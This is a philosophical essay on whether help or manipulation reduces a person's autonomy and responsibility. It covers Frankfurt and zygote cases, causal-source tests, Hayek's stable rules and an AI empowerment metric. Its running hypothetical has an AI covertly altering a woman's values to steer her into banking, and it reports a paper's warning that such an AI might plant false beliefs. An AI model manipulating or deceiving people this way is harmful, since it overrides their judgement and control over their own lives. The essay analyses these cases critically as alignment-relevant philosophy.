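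But in this version, Nellie would intervene only after Henry had decided to stay. He was therefore able to make that decision, if only for a moment, and he should have made it, so he can be at fault even on van Inwagen's premises. To remove this ability, Nellie would have to act earlier, at the first sign that he might decide to stay. If Henry had never had any other relevant ability, van Inwagen would then have to conclude that the cat's death wasn't his fault. Yet Henry would have weighed a free holiday against a promise and an animal's life in the same way, without any help from Nellie. It is easier to doubt the third premise than to believe that her presence excuses him.

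Van Inwagen's argument is more convincing about what a person failed to achieve. Suppose the earner makes her million by defrauding her customers, and her helper would have defrauded them of the same amount if she had been honest. She could not have saved their money, so it would be unreasonable to blame her for failing to save it. But we can still blame her for taking it, because she, not the helper, defrauded them.

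The earner might plead that the fraud was going to happen anyway. In his replacement principle, Frankfurt excuses someone who acts only because she could not have done otherwise, and Fischer and Ravizza don't hold a person responsible for a consequence she brings about solely because she believes she can't prevent it. But people rarely act for that reason. If the earner knew that the helper would cheat her customers whatever she did, she could have left it to the helper, so the inevitability of their loss doesn't explain why she took the money herself.

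## Helpers who shape the choice itself

Suppose the AI wants the earner to make a million dollars but never gives her any money. Left alone, she would take a modest job and spend her evenings playing the cello. The AI adjusts her mind so that money seems slightly more important to her, just enough to change her choice of job. She joins a bank instead, works hard and earns $1,000,000.

On the contribution view, the million is entirely her own doing because every dollar came from her work. The dependence view leads to the same conclusion, because she would have had a modest income if she had chosen the modest job. But the AI picked the outcome and obtained it through her decision, so both views seem incomplete.

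Philosophers have mostly discussed manipulators like this in connection with determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. *Compatibilists* think people can be free and responsible even if determinism is true. Their opponents argue that if manipulation excuses people, determinism must excuse them too. Whatever we think about determinism, both sides must then explain how a manipulated choice differs from an ordinary one.

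### Professor Plum and Ernie

In Derk Pereboom's four-case argument, Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons. Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, gives the cases roughly as follows:

1. Neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain by remote control. Just before he starts to deliberate, they press a button that makes his reasoning more selfish, knowing that he will then decide to kill White. Without them, he would not have killed her.
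2. Neuroscientists created Plum and programmed him to reason selfishly much of the time, but they do not control him directly.
3. Rigorous training at home and in his community made Plum reason this way.
4. Plum is an ordinary man in a deterministic world.

In every case, Plum meets several conditions that compatibilists have offered as sufficient for freedom. For example, the killing results from his character, he wants to be moved by the desire he acts on, and his decision-making responds to reasons. Pereboom expects us to agree that Plum isn't responsible when the neuroscientists press the button. He then argues that no difference between one case and the next could make Plum responsible, so Plum isn't responsible in the ordinary case either. According to Pereboom, this is because factors beyond Plum's control determine his decision every time.

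In Alfred Mele's zygote argument, the manipulator intervenes only at conception. In the passage that Kearns quotes, a goddess, Diana, wants a certain event to occur in thirty years. She knows the state of her deterministic universe and its laws, so she can work out which zygote, or fertilised egg, will grow into a man who brings the event about. She assembles that zygote in a woman, Mary. The man, Ernie, grows up mentally healthy and "ideally self-controlled". Thirty years later, he deliberates rationally and does what Diana wanted.

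Usher summarises the argument in three steps in *Agency, Teleological Control and Robust Causation* (2018). Ernie isn't responsible for the event, because Diana designed him to bring it about. The origin of his zygote doesn't differ in any way that matters from that of a normal zygote in a deterministic universe. So nobody who grows from a normal zygote in such a universe is responsible for anything.

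### Accepting that the manipulated man is responsible

A compatibilist can reply that Plum and Ernie are responsible. Michael McKenna calls this the *hard-line* reply, and it is easier to accept for Ernie than for Plum. *Zygote Argument Remixed* supports it by replacing Diana with an ordinary couple, John and Mary. Even if they conceive Ernie intending him to do a certain thing thirty years later, their intention seems irrelevant to whether he is responsible when he does it.

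Diana knows what she will get, whereas John and Mary can only hope, but her knowledge doesn't change Ernie's upbringing or how he deliberates. He weighs his reasons exactly as he would have if the same zygote had formed by chance. Her knowledge seems to affect how much blame she deserves more than how much he deserves.

The hard line is much more difficult to accept when neuroscientists press a button just before a man decides to kill someone he would otherwise have left alone. Fischer, himself a compatibilist, has called manipulation cases "compatibilism's dirty little secret". The hard line is also a claim about responsibility, so even if it is right, we could hold Ernie fully to blame for what he did and still think Diana directed it.

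### Looking for a relevant difference

The *soft-line* reply is that manipulation excuses people but ordinary causes do not. *Manipulation and the Zygote Argument* is one of several papers that reject Mele's claim that there is no important difference between the two. According to Buckareff, the general idea behind these papers is that the manipulated man carries out the manipulator's plan, whereas nobody has a plan for an ordinary man in a deterministic world.

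Pereboom answers by replacing the neuroscientists with a machine that came into existence by chance and affects Plum's brain in the same way. He thinks Plum would still not be responsible, even though nobody planned the machine's effects. That is plausible as a view about blame. But a plan might still make a difference to who directed the killing, since the machine wasn't trying to bring it about.

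For Fischer, responsibility depends on whether the decision-making process is the person's own. According to *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, he thinks Plum is responsible for a murder if his designers acted only at the start of his life, but not if someone manipulates him directly as he decides. Yet Usher quotes an earlier passage in which Fischer held Plum responsible even under direct manipulation. These verdicts may be consistent, because in the earlier version of the story the neuroscientists had been influencing Plum since birth. Fischer held him responsible there because Plum always reasons in this way and took responsibility for it as he grew up. But it would be strange if Plum were responsible for the murder because neuroscientists had manipulated him all his life, rather than only as he decided.

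McKenna doubts that soft-line replies can succeed for long. Whenever compatibilists propose a condition that ordinary people meet and manipulated people don't, their opponents can change the story so that the manipulated person meets it too. But soft-line replies have had some effect. Matheson (2015), in *In defence of the Four-Case Argument*, reports that Pereboom significantly weakened his argument in response to Demetriou's, a concession Matheson considers unnecessary.

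### Which cause would survive a change of circumstances

In 2017, Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias proposed a difference that they hoped would be harder to remove by changing the story. Tierney and Glick explain in *Desperately Seeking Sourcehood* that the proposal relies on an *interventionist* theory of causation. On this theory, one variable causes another if intervening to change the first would change the second.

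Deery and Nahmias compare two men who each find a wallet containing $500 and keep the money. Danny is an ordinary man in a deterministic world, whereas Diana created Manny so that he would steal. Each man's decision caused his theft, since he would have returned the wallet if he had decided to. But Diana's decision also caused Manny's theft. Deery and Nahmias say that the *causal source* of an event is whichever cause has the strongest invariant relation to it. Tierney and Glick give names to the two things that make a relation strong:

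- **Reliability:** if we hold the circumstances fixed, the relation predicts the effect for a wide range of changes to the cause.
- **Stability:** the relation continues to predict the effect across a wide range of changes in the circumstances.

Manny's and Diana's decisions are equally reliable, but Diana's is more stable, so she is the source. If a police officer had suddenly appeared, Manny's decision would not have led to a theft, whereas Diana would have planned for the officer.

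We can try this on the earner, supposing that the AI is able to go on adjusting her mind all year. In the actual circumstances, her decision to join the bank and the AI's plan predict the million equally well, because she would not have made it if either had been different. So we change the circumstances:

| Change | Does her decision still lead to the million, leaving out the AI? | Does the AI's plan still lead to it? |
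|---|---|---|
| It rains all spring | Yes | Yes |
| The bank moves to a duller office | Yes | Yes |
| Her father falls ill and needs her at home | No | Yes |
| An orchestra offers her a place | No | Yes |

If she acted on her own values, she would leave the bank for her father or the orchestra. The AI would respond by making money seem more important to her until she stayed. The outcome follows the AI's plan even when that plan conflicts with her values, so the AI is the source of the million.

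Without the AI, her own decision would be the source. Earlier events helped cause it, but a different music teacher or a chance conversation might have led her somewhere else. No single event in her past would have produced the million across so many changes in circumstances. Deery and Nahmias separate determinism from manipulation in this way.

On this account, Frankfurt's idle intervener isn't the source of anything, because he doesn't cause anything. But if he had nudged Jones even slightly, the intervener would apparently become the source, because his readiness to do more would make his plan very stable. It is odd that such a small nudge could matter so much.

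### The boss and the assassin

Tierney and Glick object that reliability and stability can point to different people. In their example, a mafia boss hires an assassin, who poisons the boss's enemy at dinner on a Thursday. The assassin's decision is more reliable because she could have chosen another method or day and the enemy would still have died, whereas the boss could decide only whether to hire someone and whom. But the boss's decision is more stable. An assassin killing for fun might have stayed at home because of a cold or a favourite film. One working for the boss would go anyway, and if she failed, he could hire another.

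Neither decision does best on both tests, so the murder has no causal source. Deery and Nahmias make being the source a requirement for responsibility, which would mean that neither the boss nor the assassin is responsible. Tierney and Glick consider several ways to avoid this:

- **Either test is enough.** The boss and the assassin are then both sources, but so is Manny, because his decision is as reliable as Diana's. Manny no longer differs from Danny.
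- **Only reliability counts.** The boss then escapes responsibility for a murder he ordered.
- **Only stability counts.** The assassin then escapes instead. So might a distracted driver who crashes at a pothole, if the pothole would have led to a crash in a wider range of circumstances than the distraction would.
- **Being a source comes in degrees.** Manny's decision then scores exactly as high as Danny's, since the two are equally reliable and equally stable.

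Treating the assassin's knowledge that the boss hired her as part of her decision would make it as stable as his, but then she would do best overall and the boss would again escape responsibility. Tierney and Glick also think it would be circular to adjust the causal model to fit our views about responsibility and then use it to find out who is responsible.

These objections are serious if the test is used to assign responsibility, but weaker if we only want to know who directed an outcome. If being a source comes in degrees, the earner is as much a source of her million as she would have been without the AI, and the AI is more of a source than she is. That seems reasonable. Tierney and Glick accept that the test can identify effective places to intervene. Anyone who wanted the earner to go back to her cello would do better to change the AI's plan than to reason with her, which is good evidence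 that the AI has more control than she has.

### Securing a goal across disturbances

Usher bases an account of control on something close to stability. An agent controls an outcome if she would bring it about despite various disturbances. Usher takes an example from William James, who compared Romeo moving towards Juliet with iron filings moving towards a magnet. Romeo climbs over a wall put in his way, whereas the filings just press against a card put in theirs.

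Usher suggests measuring this control by the fraction of similar situations in which the agent's intention would still lead to the outcome. By this measure, someone who shoots an enemy in the heart is highly responsible for his death. Someone who lets an enemy escape through a jungle with a 10% death rate, hoping he will die there, is less responsible if he does. Someone who keeps shooting until she is sure her enemy is dead is more responsible than either. This ranking is plausible for responsibility for the death, though the person who relied on the jungle may be just as wicked.

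Usher explains this with two ideas from the study of dynamical systems. An *attractor* is a state that a system reaches from many different starting points. A *bifurcation* is a point where tiny differences lead to very different results. In Usher's computer simulation, a predator keeps turning towards prey that changes direction at random, and it reaches the prey in all twenty runs. A person with a settled intention behaves like the predator, correcting her course as she goes. But the process that formed her character passed through many bifurcations, so nothing before that process was guiding her to this particular result.

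Usher therefore holds people responsible when they are the *earliest* source of such control and act for the sake of their long-term goals. How responsible a manipulated person is depends on the difference between the control she exercises and the control the manipulator exercises over her. Usher doesn't give figures, but suppose the earner would make her million in 90% of similar situations. The difference is 30 percentage points if an indoctrinator would have instilled her love of money in 60% of those situations, and zero if the AI would have done so in 90% of them.

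On this account, Plum's responsibility increases gradually from the button case to the ordinary case, which fits experiments Usher cites on how people judge manipulated agents. The account also helps to distinguish a good education, which leaves pupils with a variety of values and ways of thinking, from indoctrination, which leaves them all with the same ones.

The subtraction is harder to justify, because it assumes that the AI's control over the earner reduces her responsibility by the same amount. It also implies that just getting better at banking could make her more responsible for her fortune, even under the same manipulation. Tierney and Glick add that their distracted driver is a problem for Usher too, because the driver can be highly responsible for a crash without having any stable control over it.

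Usher takes the soft line on Plum but the hard line on Diana, because Diana's prediction covers only one exact course of events. If it had rained on the day Manny found the wallet, he might have hurried past it, and Diana could have done nothing about that. Tierney and Glick think Usher misunderstands the test. They say we should imagine a world in which it rains that day and ask what Diana would have done there. She would have foreseen the rain and changed her plan.

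The disagreement resembles the one about whether to hold the $250 payment fixed. Diana's control over the theft is fragile if we hold fixed the zygote she actually made, but nearly complete if we let her design vary with what she foresees. A helper that keeps watching and correcting has control on either reading. Deery and Nahmias argue in *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails* that determinism doesn't make perfect prediction possible in a world with laws like ours. If they are right, a real helper could not do what Diana does and would probably have to keep watching.

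### Chains that run through a second agent

Another way to distinguish Plum from an ordinary man is to deny that Plum acts at all. On the *causal theory of action*, a movement is an intentional action if the agent's mental states cause it in the right way. Donald Davidson's example of a climber shows why "in the right way" is needed. The climber wants to be rid of the man hanging from his rope and knows that he could loosen his grip. This so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the man to fall, but the climber didn't drop him intentionally.

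In 1979, Christopher Peacocke described a causal chain that includes a second person. A neurophysiologist can tell from a patient's brain what the patient intends to do, and once decides to produce exactly the nerve impulses needed to carry out the intention. The patient intends to raise his arm, and his arm goes up. Buckareff reports wide agreement that the patient hasn't raised it himself.

Myles Brand thought that all causal chains through another agent's intentions defeat the first agent's agency. John Bishop (1989), who called such chains *heteromesial*, thought that only some do. In Peacocke's case, Bishop objected that once the patient has formed his intention, it is entirely up to the neurophysiologist whether and how the patient's body moves, even if the neurophysiologist has a general policy of matching the patient's intentions.

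By contrast, a brain implant that replaces damaged tissue does not take away a patient's agency. Buckareff thinks that helpers who have pledged always to carry out a person's aims, whatever their own wishes, would be like the implant, and cites Bishop to support the view that the person and the helpers would share responsibility. The difference between a policy and a pledge looks small, and it makes most sense if only a pledge binds the helper. Pettit's favour test also checks whether the helper is bound.

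Buckareff argues that when the neuroscientists press their button, Plum is in the same position as Peacocke's patient. Plum intends to make up his mind about whether to kill White. The neuroscientists detect this and ensure that he decides as they want, so the causal chain from his intention to his decision runs through their intention. This holds even though their intention differs from his. If Maria intends to donate to Oxfam, and Mary intervenes in her brain to ensure that she donates to some famine charity or other, the chain still runs through Mary. Buckareff concludes that Plum doesn't exercise intentional agency at all, whereas an ordinary man in a deterministic world does.

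However, Peacocke's patient chose the aim and lost control only of the movement. If the neurophysiologist raises the patient's arm because the patient wants it raised, the patient's preference may still be decisive. Plum controls his movements, but the neuroscientists gave him the preference he acts on. It also seems too strong to say that a man who weighs his reasons and commits a murder isn't doing anything intentionally. The argument also doesn't cover designers who leave the person alone afterwards, and Buckareff is unsure whether the soft line is the best reply in that case.

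Persuasion is also hard to classify. A friend who talks the earner into joining the bank intervenes in her deliberation on purpose. Buckareff could say that the earner still guides her own response to the friend's arguments. Usher similarly says that a friend's advice doesn't have a robust effect on what a person intends. But a far more capable helper might know which true facts would lead her to join the bank, and have others ready in case those failed. It could control the outcome as firmly as the neuroscientists do, even though it would press no buttons and she would be responding to reasons throughout.

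### Whether a history condition is enough

The contribution view and the dependence view both start from the person's choice, so a helper can shape that choice without changing whether either view counts the outcome as self-directed. The preference view has the same gap unless it adds conditions, like Begon's, on how people form their preferences.

We could try to repair the dependence view by asking whether she would have chosen differently if her earlier values had been different. If the AI keeps adjusting her mind, she would have ended up at the bank however much she loved the cello, which shows what is wrong in that case. But if the AI gave her only one small push, a stronger love of the cello would have kept her out of the bank, unless we assume the AI would have pushed harder.

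A *history condition* deals with the push directly by requiring that a person's values came about in an acceptable way. Two versions are Fischer's requirement that the decision-making process be the person's own and Nesov's condition that nothing has overwritten the person. The condition works well for the earner, because she already had values and the AI changed them without going through her judgement. So although she earned every dollar, the million is less her own doing than if she had come to care about money by thinking it over.

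It works less well for Ernie, who had no earlier values for Diana to override because he didn't exist before she made him. A condition that forbids only overriding would therefore count his act as his own. Anyone who wants the condition to forbid design as well would have to explain why getting one's starting point from a goddess is worse than getting it from chance. Mickelson argues that Mele's original argument is invalid and considers a new version, in which Ernie's problem is *constitutive luck*, meaning luck in the traits that make him who he is. Everyone would then have the same problem, whether or not determinism is true.

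Some compatibilists hope that people can make their traits their own through later decisions. Neil Levy, whose argument Usher discusses, replies that luck affects these decisions too. An easy decision reflects traits the person already had by luck, while a difficult one may depend on a passing mood. Usher answers that no one exists without a character and then gets a lucky or unlucky one, because a person's central traits are part of what makes her who she is. This is a good defence of Ernie, but it doesn't excuse what the AI did to the earner, because she already had a character when it intervened.

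Pereboom's accidental machine raises a different problem for history conditions. Suppose a stray magnetic field, instead of the AI, had made the earner fonder of money. The change would have bypassed her judgement in the same way, so she would have lost as much autonomy, but no other agent would have been directing her towards a million dollars. We can use a history condition to identify the loss of autonomy in both cases. To identify the AI's control, we also need a test like Deery and Nahmias's or Usher's, based on whether the AI would have secured the outcome in other circumstances.

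Neither loss automatically removes her responsibility. If she cheated the bank's customers after one slight push, we would probably still blame her, since people often resist stronger temptations. If the AI had pushed until she could no longer take the customers' interests seriously, she would have a much better excuse.

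## Whether the helper's reasons matter when its action is the same

An AI that makes the earner fonder of money does something to her that an AI giving her a flat $1,000,000 does not. It is harder to see how two helpers could differ if they take the same action. If she earns $999,750, a helper that gives a flat $1,000,000 and a helper that ensures she ends up with $1,999,750 both pay her $1,000,000. Yet the second speaker in *Free to Optimize* thinks the helper aiming for the exact total interferes more with her life.

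The first speaker finds this alarming. If the second speaker is right, how far the earner directs her life depends on the calculation behind the payment as well as on the payment itself. A well-meaning AI could pay her the right sum at the right time and still make her life less self-directed because it worked out the payment in the wrong way. The second speaker also takes one box in Newcomb's problem, on the grounds that only results matter, and someone who thinks that should presumably not mind how the AI calculated the payment.

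The second speaker replies that people can care how they achieve an outcome, including how their helper decides. This answers the charge of inconsistency, since someone can choose whatever means work best and still want something besides money. But it doesn't explain why she should care how the AI decides when she never sees its calculation and gets the same million either way.

### What the helper would have done

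One reader of the essay suggested a simpler account, in which what matters is how the AI would have acted if the person had worked harder or less hard. This makes the second speaker's preference much less peculiar. A hospital patient who sleeps until morning has the same night whether or not the call cord by her bed works, but she still has good reason to want it to work. Similarly, the earner can want her work to affect her total without caring about the AI's thoughts.

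To see whether the two accounts ever disagree, we need helpers that would respond to her in the same way for different reasons. Suppose a clerk pays her from a printed table that lists a payment for every level of earnings. Because of a printer's mistake that the clerk hasn't noticed, every payment brings her total to $1,999,750. Nobody intends her to have that amount, yet she can't change it by working, just as she couldn't if an AI had chosen the figure for her.

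Suppose two helpers each pay everyone a million dollars and would never pay more or less. One has forecast a recipient's earnings to the dollar, and the other hasn't looked at them. It would be strange if the forecast alone made the recipient's outcome less self-directed, since a waiter who knows what a regular customer will order hasn't ordered for her.

The reader's account handles both cases better. A helper's reasons are still good evidence of what it would do in situations nobody has listed. If the earner won a lottery, the clerk would keep paying from the table and her total would rise, whereas an AI that wanted an exact total would pay her less. The second speaker makes a related point, that in the original case an AI that wasn't trying to bring her total to $1,000,000 would probably not have given her exactly $250.

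The helper's reasons also affect what she owes the helper. A neighbour might clear the snow from her path on any morning she hasn't done it by eight, either out of kindness or because he is trying to sell the house next door. She has more reason to thank him if he does it out of kindness, but his motive doesn't change how much of the path she cleared herself.

Another reader imagines a man who has a stake in a tie-breaking vote and secretly sets up a machine to shoot the voter if she votes the wrong way. She votes the way he wants, so the machine never fires. The reader presumes that the man has still committed a crime. His reasons might affect how wicked we think he is, but whatever they were, the voter could not have voted the other way and survived.

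### Help by stable rules

Yudkowsky found a model for his solution in *stare decisis*, the legal principle that courts should follow earlier decisions. The usual justification is that people can make contracts and plans only if they can predict what the courts will do. A judge who tried to improve on the law in every case might reach some better decisions, but nobody could rely on them beforehand. Until he learned this justification, Yudkowsky thought the principle was mere respect for the past, as if engineers had to treat their predecessors' designs as binding.

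Yudkowsky thinks that if anything in the world resembled a god, people would pray to it. Nobody prays to gravity to spare an aeroplane, because people understand that gravity doesn't adapt to individuals, and they use it for their own purposes. A powerful helper could likewise improve the rules of the world and then leave people to do what they can within them. One reader suggested starting with accidental death, illness and asteroids. Yudkowsky claims only that any other solution should be at least as good as this one.

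A reader who defended precedent also argued that a judge whose decision will bind later judges has an incentive to find a good rule instead of favouring the more likeable party. For example, when a decent person drives carelessly into someone loathsome who did nothing wrong, the decent person should pay. Another reader objected that a consistent system endlessly repeats mistakes that an inconsistent one can correct. This is a real drawback of consistency, since a helper that pays everyone the same flat sum will give no more to a family that has just lost its home in a flood, even if it knows exactly what they need.

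Someone else pointed out that the economist Friedrich Hayek had already argued for a predictable legal environment. *The Road to Serfdom* (Hayek, 1944) holds that in a free country the government follows rules announced in advance, so that people can foresee how it will use its powers and plan accordingly. Hayek compares such rules to the Highway Code, and contrasts them with orders telling people where to drive. The state can still act under such rules. When it checks weights and measures, for example, traders can foresee what it will do and take it into account. This fits the second speaker's view that a flat $1 million can interfere less than $250.

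Hayek argues partly that the state should leave the details of a situation to the people involved because only they fully know its circumstances. This is a weaker reason for a far more capable helper to hold back, because it might know the earner's circumstances better than she does. But Hayek also argues that a state that adjusts its actions to the circumstances of the moment becomes unpredictable, which makes it harder for individuals to plan. This second objection would apply even to a helper that always knew best.

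The reader who preferred fixed benefits similarly didn't want an official wondering whether the money would encourage the claimant to laze around the house. This reader admitted that real bureaucracies are more like an idiot savant than a nearly all-knowing AI, but still thought the comparison with AI useful. Hayek's later book *The Constitution of Liberty* also argues that individuals have little to fear from general laws but much to fear from the administrators who carry them out. Pettit would object too that an official with this much discretion leaves the claimant dependent on someone's favour.

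However, a rule can be stable and easy to understand and still give people no control over their outcomes. "Everyone will finish the year with exactly $1,999,750" is a short rule, and a helper could announce it decades ahead. Hayek would reject it because it aims at a result. He argues that a government has to treat different people differently to produce the same result for them, and this helper would have to pay each person a different sum. A simpler objection is that the earner lacks control, since she could predict the helper perfectly and still be unable to change her total by working. So the rules must be predictable and also let her outcomes vary with what she does.

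### A rule-maker who foresees the results

One reader asked whether people would have to be better optimisers than the AI for this solution to work, since otherwise the AI would still determine what happens. Another wanted "fundamental choices, not choices within a scheme" that the AI had devised.

Hayek's account makes this worry more serious. He says the most important mark of a formal rule is that nobody knows its concrete effects, including whom it will help and what they will use it for. If the state can foresee exactly how each option will affect particular people, it chooses between their ends whenever it chooses an option. The lawgiver is then using the law on people instead of giving them a tool to use themselves.

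Yudkowsky's AI can forecast a year's income to the dollar. Suppose it is choosing between two rules for taxing salaries, and foresees that the earner would go into banking under the first and teach music under the second. She is free to respond to either rule as she likes. But if the AI picks the first because it wants her to be a banker, it has selected the rule for the response it would get, much as Diana did with her zygote.

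Hayek seems to treat foreseeing a result as the same as aiming at it. Elsewhere in the chapter, he is more careful. He accepts building regulations and factory laws even when the legislator clearly knows their short-run effects on particular people, as long as those effects don't guide the choice of law. By that standard, an AI that foresaw the earner's career but chose the tax for other reasons would not be using the law on her.

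The helper's reasons therefore matter more when it chooses a rule than when it chose a payment. But we can still express the difference in terms of what the AI would have done. If the earner had been someone who would respond to the first rule by teaching, an AI that wanted her in banking would have chosen a different rule, while an AI with no interest in her career would have chosen the same one.

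Applying one rule to many people also limits how closely the helper can steer any of them. A tax that sends the earner into banking will affect millions of other careers, and the AI can't choose each of those careers with a single tax rate. It could regain that control by adding exceptions until the rule fitted each person, which is a good reason to insist that the rules be simple as well as general.

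### Rules that nobody can follow

Simple rules may be hard to achieve. A reader worried that the improvements people want depend on complicated human concepts, so applying the rules might in effect require a mind. People would then live in a world controlled by an alien intelligence, even if a friendly one. The reader suggested that the system might at least seem like a person, since people are good at reasoning about other people.

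A reply that appears to be Yudkowsky's distinguishes two kinds of simplicity, having a short description and being easy for people to predict. The shortest full description of how a judge thinks would be far longer than Maxwell's equations, the basic laws of electromagnetism. Yet most people find a judge easier to predict, because they can work through the case in a similar way. A mind much more capable than theirs would be harder to predict even in this way. But people need to understand only the rules, not the process that produced them, just as a patient can follow a dosage table without knowing the chemistry behind it.

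Existing law does badly by this standard. Yudkowsky notes that nobody can know all the regulations, and proposes that a person should be able to read the entire law in a month while sleeping eight hours a night. A reader suggested a tax code about a page long, listing rates and a few deductions. Others objected that defining income or a charity would take many more pages, and that courts and regulators have to settle later whatever the statute leaves out.

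That objection is especially serious if the helper also interprets the rules. If a helper promises everyone "a reasonable income", the rule is very short, but the helper must then decide what is reasonable for each person. Hayek complains that words such as "fair" and "reasonable" give judges and officials this kind of discretion. A longer rule with fewer gaps might leave people more control, if they could still work out how it applied to them.

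### When people expect a rescue

Good rules don't remove the other danger Yudkowsky describes, that people will stop trying if they expect the helper to save them. He admits that overhelpful parents don't affect every child this way, but one reader expected to lose all motivation to work after learning that someone had made the rules easier than those of independent life.

A helper might try to prevent this by denying that it will step in and then doing so anyway. Yudkowsky remarks that this didn't work very well for Alan Greenspan and Ben Bernanke, who successively chaired the American central bank. This is probably because people learn from the first rescue. *The Constitution of Liberty* describes how a government may intend a decision to apply to only one situation, but people then expect the same in similar circumstances.

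A far more capable helper might hide its rescues better, perhaps by making them look like good luck. But the earner would then keep her motivation without gaining any control, and Yudkowsky's objection to pretending would still apply.

Another possibility is to change people so that they no longer relax when they expect help. Yudkowsky would rather change their surroundings first, and one way is to lower the floor. Someone who can earn $999,750 gains nothing by working if the floor is $1,000,000, but gains $979,750 if it is $20,000. This works only if she believes the helper will not pay more when she gets into trouble. A kind helper may struggle to convince her of that unless it can bind itself in advance.

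### Measuring what help should preserve

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose that an AI should aim to increase people's power, which they measure by how many different goals a person could attain. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive a revised version from a list of axioms. Leaving out a discount for delay, and with the setting they favour, one person's power is:

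power in bits = log₂ Σ (chance of attaining the goal if she pursued it)²

The sum covers all the goals she might have. If she can choose any of *k* goals and be certain of attaining it, her power is log₂ *k*.

Suppose the earner can reliably make $0, $500,000, $999,750 or $1,200,000, and her possible goals are the totals she might end up with. Without a helper she can reach four totals, which gives her 2 bits of power. A flat gift of $1,000,000 raises each total by the same amount, so she still has 2 bits. If the helper instead guarantees her at least $1,000,000, she can reach only two totals and has 1 bit. If the helper always brings her to the same exact total, she has 0 bits.

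The measure therefore follows the dependence view, except that it varies the person's goal instead of her effort. It gives no weight to her share of the work. In the 2025 paper's experiment, a simulated person wanted to reach a square behind a locked door, and a robot with no information about this goal learned to increase the person's power. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, so the person only had to walk through.

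The formula also leaves out the helper's reasons, since it depends only on what the helper would do in each situation. But the proposed AI does not aim at any particular result for anyone, because it never forms a belief about what a person wants. Hayek's ideal lawgiver is ignorant in a similar way.

Heitzig and Potham also prove that, under certain assumptions, their AI would do well to commit in advance to how it will act, since a person can plan better when she knows what it will do. The aim of increasing her power therefore leads the AI to be predictable. Their measure of power may even give too much weight to predictability. If a lottery gave the earner one of four totals with equal probability whatever she did, her power would be −2 bits, lower than with an exact total, even though she has no control over her total in either case.

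The measure accounts for human error, so the AI would not offer a person endless options. If she is more likely to choose wrongly from a longer menu, the paper puts the best number of options at roughly (*e*^β − 1), where β measures how reliably she picks what she wants. When β is 3, that is about 19 options, and under the same model she would pick the one she wanted only about 53% of the time. Offering her that many options seems a poor way to protect her control.

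The measure doesn't rule out deception either. Heitzig and Potham warn that their AI might give people false beliefs about how others will behave if this helped those people attain more goals, and they suggest penalising it for doing so. The measure also doesn't by itself discourage people from relying on the helper, since someone who could attain nothing without it may still score highly while it is running. Heitzig and Potham would therefore make the AI assume a small chance that it will start acting at random, or even trying to reduce people's power, so that it has a reason to leave people able to manage without it.

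## How people judge responsibility for shared outcomes

Much of the argument about helpers rests on judgements about particular cases, such as the judgement that the father who never touches the bicycle gets no credit for the ride. Philosophers usually rely on their own judgements, while psychologists have collected other people's, typically by describing a team that succeeds or fails and asking how responsible each member was.

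These experiments can show which concept people use and when, but not which concept is right. If most people thought that an idle backup reduced the earner's credit, we would have a reason to re-examine Frankfurt's argument, but the majority could be mistaken. Participants may also interpret "responsible" differently, some as causing an outcome and others as deserving praise or blame for it.

### Lifting a box together

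In *Actual and counterfactual effort contribute to responsibility attributions in collaborative tasks*, Xiang, Landy and colleagues (2023) tested whether people judge team members by what they did or by what they could have done. They ran four experiments with 717 participants in all and checked the result on data from another 99.

In the task, two contestants on an imaginary game show try to lift a box. Each contestant's strength is the most force she can exert, and her effort is the fraction of that strength she uses, so her force is her strength multiplied by her effort. The box rises if their combined force at least equals its weight. Participants see all these figures and then assign credit or blame to each contestant.

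The task separates force from effort, which usually go together. When a weak and a strong contestant exerted the same force, the weak one was trying harder. Participants gave her more credit if the box went up, and gave the strong one more blame if it did not. When both used the same fraction of their strength, participants gave them similar credit and blame, even though the strong one exerted more force.

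This counts against the contribution view as a description of how people judge, because each contestant's contribution to the lift was the force they applied. If people judge earnings the same way, they might care more about how hard the earner worked for her money than about the fact that she made 99.975% of it.

Effort alone doesn't fully explain these judgements. The researchers compared seven models of how people assign responsibility. Three use only a contestant's actual force, strength or effort. Three use the probability that the outcome would have changed if the contestant, her partner or either of them had made a different effort. The seventh, which fit best, averages the actual-effort model with the one that considers changes in either contestant's effort. Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues report in *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions*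 that its correlation with people's judgements was 0.92 for failures and 0.90 for successes, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

Suppose a box weighs 6 and the helper, whose strength is 10, lifts with 60% effort. That is already enough. The person has a strength of only 2 but uses all of it. For a success, the model considers every lower effort each could have made. The box would have gone up however little the person tried, whereas two thirds of the helper's lower efforts would have left it on the ground. The present author calculated these scores from the models' formulas:

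| Basis for credit | Person | Helper |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the force | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Effort | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Chance that less effort would have changed the outcome | 0 | 0.67 |
| The same, also considering the partner's alternatives | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Average of this last score and effort | 0.58 | 0.72 |

The best model therefore assigns the person considerable credit for a lift that would have succeeded without her. But the contestants in these experiments always matched in strength, effort or force, so participants never judged a pair as unequal as this one. Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues say that if an adult and a toddler lift a box together, it is natural to attribute the success to the adult.

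Scoring effort as a fraction of ability also has the odd result that a more capable helper scores lower for giving the same help. If the helper's strength were 1,000 and it still exerted a force of 6, its effort score would drop from 0.60 to 0.006.

People seem to judge rewards slightly differently from responsibility. In the first two experiments of *People reward others based on their willingness to exert effort*, Xiang, Landy and colleagues asked 360 participants to give the contestants bonuses. Actual effort alone describes the bonuses best, with no adjustment for what might have happened otherwise. So someone could hold the earner less responsible for her million because the AI would have supplied it, and still think she should be paid in full for a year of hard work.

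### Who would have been decisive

In larger teams, often no single person's action makes a difference. *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2013) describes a siege in London in which three police marksmen shot an armed barrister. The post-mortem found that each of the three wounds could have killed him on its own. By the but-for test, no marksman caused the death, yet the three wounds were the official causes of death.

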